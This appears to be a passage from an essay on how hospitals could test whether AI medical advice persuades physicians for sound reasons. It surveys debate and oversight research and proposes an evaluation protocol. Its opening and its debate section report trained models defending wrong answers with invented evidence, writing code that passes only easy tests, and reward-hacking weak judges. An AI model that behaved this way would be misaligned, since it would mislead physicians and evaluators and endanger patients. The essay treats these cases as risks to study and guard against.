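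The training made evaluators approve more of the model's answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. Evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it. With a more general reward, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained models defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and with subtly flawed arguments. In a programming task, the model learned to write programs that passed the simple tests evaluators usually tried but failed harder ones.

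Nobody had told these models to mislead anyone. They were small and are now obsolete. Evaluators with more than three minutes would probably have caught more mistakes, but a physician may have no more time than that.

If a hospital trained its system on whether physicians accepted its estimates, it would be repeating the experiment. It would be safer to wait for the scan result and then reward the system for reducing the squared error of the physician's final estimate. The system would then lose reward for persuading a physician who had been right.

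### Advisor games

*Advisor games*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, proposes a demanding test of whether a person understands why a decision is good. A human judge questions two AI advisors that recommend different decisions. One is trying to help the judge do well and the other is trying to make the judge do badly, but the judge doesn't know which is which. The helpful advisor passes if the judge can reliably make good decisions however the hostile one behaves. For the blood clot, one advisor might argue for 80% and the other for 20%.

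Christiano found a serious flaw in the game. Suppose the judge already trusts a particular program, and the helpful advisor always reports that program's answer. If the hostile advisor claims that the program gives a different answer, the two must disagree about some step of the calculation. The judge can ask both for the result halfway through, find which half contains the disagreement, and keep halving until only one step is left to check. A million steps take only about 20 rounds. The judge always identifies the helpful advisor but learns nothing about why the program's answer is right, so if the program is wrong about clots, the judge will be too.

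He suggested several remedies, such as preventing the judge from knowing anything about the advisor's program, or examining each solution to see whether it would still work if the program failed, but none seemed very satisfactory to him. An evaluator of a medical system faces the same problem. A physician who accepts an estimate of 80% because of the system's record may be acting sensibly, but their acceptance doesn't show that the medical argument was good.

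### Debate between AIs

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a related method in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them. The researchers hoped that it would be harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after either a debate or a conversation with one AI advisor, whose side the researchers chose at random. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after conversations with one advisor. Participants' stated confidence was also more accurate after debates, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335.

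In the single advisor's results, the fact that someone was persuaded was only weak evidence that the advisor was right. The advisor won people over 74.7% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and 50.7% of the time when it was wrong and they were right, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. In the earlier example of 100 disagreements, those rates would give 67 correct answers, fewer than always following the system. People might respond differently to an advisor they knew was usually right.

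Debate helped mostly by keeping people from abandoning right answers. Of the people who started with the right answer and were more than 70% confident, 13.1% changed to a wrong answer after a debate, compared with 26.7% after talking to one advisor. Of those who were confident but wrong, 33.3% changed to the right answer after a debate and 41.9% after talking to one advisor, a difference that could be due to chance. If specialists behave the same way, debate would make a confident physician less likely to give up a correct estimate of 20%, but not necessarily more likely to give up a mistaken one.

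In a later study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a larger improvement. They asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half of them to begin with a false general belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3%, which is worse than a coin toss, to 57.6%, while a single advisor left it at about 50%. Combining several people's answers after a debate, weighted by their confidence, gave 65.3%. None of the judges in either study was a specialist in the subject.

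Carro and colleagues' results are a reason not to save physicians' time by using AI models as judges instead. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of a much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps AI judges. One model solved a programming or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree with the solution. The critic helped in three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked less after hearing from the critic. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first comment, so a hospital might need only one short critique.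 The hospital should first test whether the critic catches errors that physicians miss, and whether physicians check its claims.

Debate can also make training safer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker AI judge approved its solutions. Without a critic, the judge's approval rose while the solutions got worse. Training a critic alongside the model to argue against its solutions made accuracy peak about two percentage points higher and stay high for much longer. But the critiques needed a length limit. Without one, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers.

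### Arguing the opposite and checking the facts

Even without a debate, an evaluator can run a control by having the system argue against physicians' estimates for past patients whose outcomes are known, whether or not its own analysis supports doing so. If the system moves physicians nearly as far when they were right as when they were wrong, then persuading a physician to accept its 80% estimate is poor evidence that the estimate is sound. Rahman and colleagues' single advisor is a control of this kind.

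The control may make a system look safer than it is. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe, although the judge was a language model. A system that is sincerely mistaken might therefore argue for the wrong answer better than one that is only following instructions. The test should include the system's real mistakes as well as arguments it was instructed to make.

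Someone other than the physician can check the cited facts. In the dermatology study, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. So judgments about citations can help show whether an answer is right, even though individual physicians often misjudged the citations when CORA was wrong. Those physicians had already seen CORA's answer. A checker who hasn't seen the system's estimate would have less reason to see support in a passage that doesn't provide it.

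The checker should confirm that the low oxygen reading is in the chart and that the system's likelihood ratio matches the one in the cited study. The checker should also assess whether the reading favours a clot over the physician's alternative, such as pneumonia. The system can cite a finding correctly and still omit contrary ones, so the checker needs the whole chart.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

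A method can improve decisions and still be manipulative. Suppose a system frightened physicians with warnings about lawsuits, but only when it was almost certainly right. The physicians would make fewer mistakes, but they would be responding to fear rather than to the evidence. An honest argument based on a mistyped blood result, on the other hand, may mislead a physician without being manipulative.

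Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. Some define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. That definition covers the lawsuit warnings, but not a system that cites three favourable findings and hides the unfavourable ones, because the physician is still reasoning, only from a biased sample.

Robert Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions depart from standards that the manipulator accepts. By this definition, hiding the findings is manipulation if the system's own analysis gives them weight. A program would also be manipulative if it used a witness's report to convince someone that a cab was probably Blue when its own calculation gave only 41%.

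Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. On that definition, disclosing the system's aim and how it chose its evidence would remove much of the problem. But disclosure doesn't seem to be enough, because people can know that a salesman is making them feel guilty and still buy the car.

For Moti Gorin, whether influence is manipulative depends on whether it is meant to track reasons. A politician who uses a sound argument only because it polls well could still be manipulating voters. Michael Klenk similarly describes manipulation as careless influence, in which the manipulator aims for an effect without caring whether the influence reveals reasons to the other person.

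Wen and colleagues' models are a hard case for accounts that depend on intentions, because the developers didn't want evaluators to believe falsehoods and it is unclear whether the models intended anything. Klenk's account fits better, because the training rewarded approval whether or not an answer was right. It also suggests that an evaluator can investigate how the system came to use a particular argument. If a system mentions low oxygen because low oxygen affects the chance of a clot, it is giving a reason, but if it does so because physicians usually give in when they hear about oxygen, it is manipulating them, even if the reading is accurate.

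The system can adapt its argument to the physician without being manipulative, for example by leaving out what the physician already knows or by using counts instead of percentages because people understand counts better. If the physician learned how the system chose its evidence, they shouldn't feel tricked. If a cited fact turned out to be false, the physician's estimate should move back.

### A test an evaluator could run

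The following protocol tests physicians on past cases, so no patient's treatment depends on it.

1. **Collect the cases.** Choose patients whose outcomes are known but who were not in the system's training data. The physician and the system each record a probability and their reasons without seeing the other's. Keep the cases where the two estimates would lead to different decisions, and a sample of the others.

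2. **Include enough mistakes by the system.** Only 48 of the 736 decisions in the dermatology study showed whether physicians would keep a right answer against wrong advice. To distinguish a method with which physicians do so 80% of the time from one with which they do so 50% of the time, a study needs about 39 such decisions per method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the system is wrong in 30% of disagreements, that means about 130 disagreements per method. It needs more if each physician judges several cases, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

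3. **Assign the methods at random.** For each disputed case, the physician sees the system's number alone, the number with its past record, the reasons, or the reasons with a short critique from a second system. As a control, another group simply reconsiders the case without advice.

4. **Change some of the facts.** Tell physicians beforehand that some charts contain alterations. If the system's case relies on an operation three weeks ago with a likelihood ratio of 4, show some physicians a version in which the operation was three years ago and no longer matters. Someone who would otherwise have reached 80% should now reach about 50%. If both groups end up at 80%, the operation isn't what convinced them.

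5. **Reverse some of the arguments.** In some of the cases where the physician and the system agreed, have the system argue for the opposite conclusion using only true facts. Don't reveal any outcomes until the physicians have finished, because learning that the system was wrong would affect how they treat its later advice. Explain the reversed arguments afterwards.

6. **Ask what changed the physician's mind.** Each physician gives a final probability and names the finding that mattered most. A checker who doesn't know either estimate looks it up in the chart and the cited source.

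7. **Score the results.** Report the average squared error of the final probabilities, and report separately how often physicians accepted right and wrong advice. If the test contains more of the system's mistakes than the hospital would normally see, weight the cases to match the normal rate. A hospital that considers a missed clot worse than an unnecessary scan should also count the cost of the resulting decisions.

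8. **Compare with simpler policies.** The method should beat keeping the physician's estimate, using the system's estimate, and using the overall frequency of clots among the disputed cases, which was 70% in the scoring example above. It should also beat asking physicians to think again. Reject a method that moves physicians just as far when its main fact is false, even if it has the lowest error.
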